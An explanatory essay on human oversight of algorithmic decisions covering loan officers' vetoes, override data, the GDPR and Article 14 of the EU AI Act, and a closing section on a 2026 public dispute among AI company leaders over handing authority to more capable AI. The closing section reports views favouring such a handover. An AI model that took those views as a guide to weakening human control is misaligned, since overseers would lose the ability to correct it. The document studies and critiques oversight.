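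Some decisions have no correct answer. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently between a treatment that offers more time and one that offers better health while it lasts. A system might predict each patient's choice very well, but the patient still has to consent, and she may change her mind while she thinks about it. The same is true of public decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not say whether the judge or the algorithm did better without first deciding how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a new crime. Somebody has to make that choice, but it need not be the person who handles each case. A legislature can make it by setting the weights in public, but a bail judge who accepts a recommendation without knowing how it weighs the two harms has not made it.

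Accountability requires a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. The officer who signed OQ's refusal in the opening example couldn't do this, because she didn't know the reasons for the score. Keeping her would give the bank someone to blame but wouldn't give OQ an explanation. The manager who chose the system, can obtain its records and can stop using it is much better placed to answer for it. A useful test is to ask the person responsible to explain a few past decisions to someone affected by them.

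Finally, people may need to correct or replace the system later, which is a strong reason to keep some human judgement even where it lowers accuracy today. If a hospital's staff only ever approve the system's diagnoses, the hospital will eventually have no independent diagnoses to compare with them and perhaps nobody able to make any. Letting staff veto individual diagnoses is a poor way to prevent this, since people who see the system's answer first get little practice at reaching their own. The hospital could instead have physicians diagnose a random 2% of cases before they see the system's answer. It should also rehearse working without the system, because the power to switch it off is of little use if the staff can't cope afterwards.

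### When a veto adds accuracy

Suppose a system makes every decision unless a person overrides it. When she agrees with the system, the result is the same as it would have been without her. Her effect on accuracy therefore comes entirely from her overrides:

Correct decisions gained = system errors she corrects − new errors she introduces

Letting a person override the system improves accuracy only if the overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged.

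The hypothetical loan officer sees 1,000 applications and disagrees with the system on 64 of them. She corrects 30 of its errors and introduces 34 of her own, which leaves the bank with four fewer correct decisions. The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues did worse by this measure. In 736 decisions, they ended up right on about 31 that the AI got wrong and wrong on about 67 that it got right.

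Errors don't all cost the same, so the full rule weights them. The veto is worth keeping if:

Errors corrected × their average cost > errors introduced × their average cost + cost of the person's time

Leaving her salary aside, the loan officer's veto pays for itself if the errors she corrects cost at least 13% more on average than the ones she introduces (34 ÷ 30). For the dermatology physicians to do more good than harm, the errors they corrected would have to be, on average, a little over twice as harmful as the ones they introduced. Physicians might mostly catch dangerous mistakes and introduce harmless ones, but this needs to be tested.

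A veto becomes harder to justify as the system improves, because the person has fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations to wrongly override. The table assumes an officer who catches 20% of the system's errors, and shows how rarely she must override correct recommendations to fix as many errors as she introduces.

| System's accuracy | Correct recommendations she can override |
|---|---|
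| 85% | 1 in 28 |
| 95% | 1 in 95 |
| 99% | 1 in 495 |

If the system is right 99% of the time, she could wrongly intervene in only about two of every 1,000 correct recommendations. Very few people are that restrained, and someone who was might have stopped checking the recommendations.

The rule measures only how the veto affects current decisions, so it leaves out the value of practice, of an explanation or of a patient's right to choose. An organisation can keep a veto for those reasons, but it should then say how much the veto reduces accuracy.

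### Why this takes override data

Under a policy that "staff make the final decision", staff might never override the system, or they might override it well or badly. To find out which is happening, the bank needs to record the system's recommendation, the officer's decision and her reason, and then check whether the recommendation and the decision were right.

To find out whether a reviewer improves on the system's decisions, an organization only has to check her overrides, since the other decisions would have been the same without her. To find out how many errors she misses, it would also need to check a sample of the others. If 70% of her overrides are correct, about 50 yes-or-no cases are usually enough to show that they do better than chance, but if 55% are correct, it takes nearly 800.

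Finding out who was right is difficult because refused loans raise the same selective labels problem as the bail trial. For small loans, the bank could approve a random tenth of the applications she wants to refuse and see whether those borrowers repay. A hospital can't take this kind of risk with patients, but it could ask independent experts to review the full record without telling them which answer came from the physician.

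The reasons for overrides are valuable because they may show that some are much better than others. Suppose the loan officer's 64 overrides divide like this:

| Reason for override | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the system didn't have | 20 | 5 |
| General impression of the application | 10 | 29 |

Her veto as a whole loses four correct decisions. If the bank allowed only overrides based on new evidence, it would gain 15, and its accuracy would be 86.5% instead of the system's 85%. So the best policy may be a limited veto. The bank would have to ask to see the evidence, though, or she might start describing her impressions as evidence.

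### What the law requires

A European bank that found its officers' overrides harmful might not be allowed to remove the officers. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. This rule, which OQ's case depended on, has exceptions, for example where the person gives explicit consent or the automated decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

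The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
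- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Another article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people by their face or other biometric features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, it does not require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

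The Act as adopted in 2024 applied Article 14 to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared what 41 policies require of human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people are unable to perform the required oversight. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

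Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it before the agency went ahead.

One fair reply to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms in general is that their ability depends on the task and the design. The law students who reviewed default judgments caught most of the assistant's mistakes because a link took them to the relevant page. Article 14 puts duties on the designers of a system as well as its overseers, so it could lead to more tools like that one. But this doesn't help an agency whose staff have four minutes and no link. Telling overseers to be aware of automation bias is not enough either, since Skitka's training on it did not reduce errors of omission.

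Another reply is that oversight has purposes other than accuracy. Overseers can stop a system that has plainly gone wrong, or listen to people who say the data about them are false. They may do both well even if they are poor at overriding ordinary decisions. But these jobs are narrower than reviewing every decision, and they call for different staffing, because an appeals officer needs more time for each case and so must handle fewer of them.

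Critics of Green's approach could also say that weak oversight is better than none, and that a government told to produce evidence that oversight works might drop the overseer and keep the algorithm. That is a real risk if an agency treats the algorithm and its oversight as separate questions. Under Green's proposal, the agency would also have to justify the algorithm, and failing to find workable oversight would count against using it. His demand for evidence seems right, and it fits Article 14 better than it may appear to, because oversight is hard to call "effective" if nobody has measured its effect.

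### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about a much larger version of this question, whether people should hand decisions to AI systems far more capable than themselves. Mills reported on 25 November that some employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. She also quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even if people made worse decisions.

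Executives at other companies had already spoken up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He had told the UN Security Council in September that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control".

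Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to the belief that a handover is bound to happen, which he calls the "silent consensus". In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball presents the argument in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) as his own view, not necessarily OpenAI's.

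On the day of Mills's report, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios, which published the report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

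Amodei mainly argued that the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end. He opposes the first but thinks the second is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his examples of "AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end". He would still slow or stop some uses, to limit job disruption or to prevent AI from developing more powerful AI without enough human supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

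Both sides reject AI government and sell products that automate more and more work, so they are closer than a reader of the headlines might think. Amodei's distinction is useful for clear cases. Whether a car stopped in time has a correct answer, so the veto rule applies. A driver who keeps grabbing the wheel may make the journey more dangerous. How much a country should spend on roads is a choice about values, and a better forecast wouldn't entitle anyone to make it for the voters.

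Many important decisions fall between the two. Scoring one defendant's risk is a task, but a system that settled every bail case in a country would in effect set that country's detention policy. Castro writes that the two questions are becoming harder to separate, and cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding the financial and political systems they depend on. That could happen through many separate decisions to automate a task, each of which improved accuracy. So a government would have to consider all the tasks it has handed over to AI together, as well as each one separately.

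Defenders of human control need to specify what people will check and whether they are able to check it. The policy that "people should stay in control" leaves out both, as does a bank's promise that its officers decide. Amodei's call for human supervision of AI development needs the same detail. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. The engineers' control over that code depends on how many of Claude's mistakes they find.
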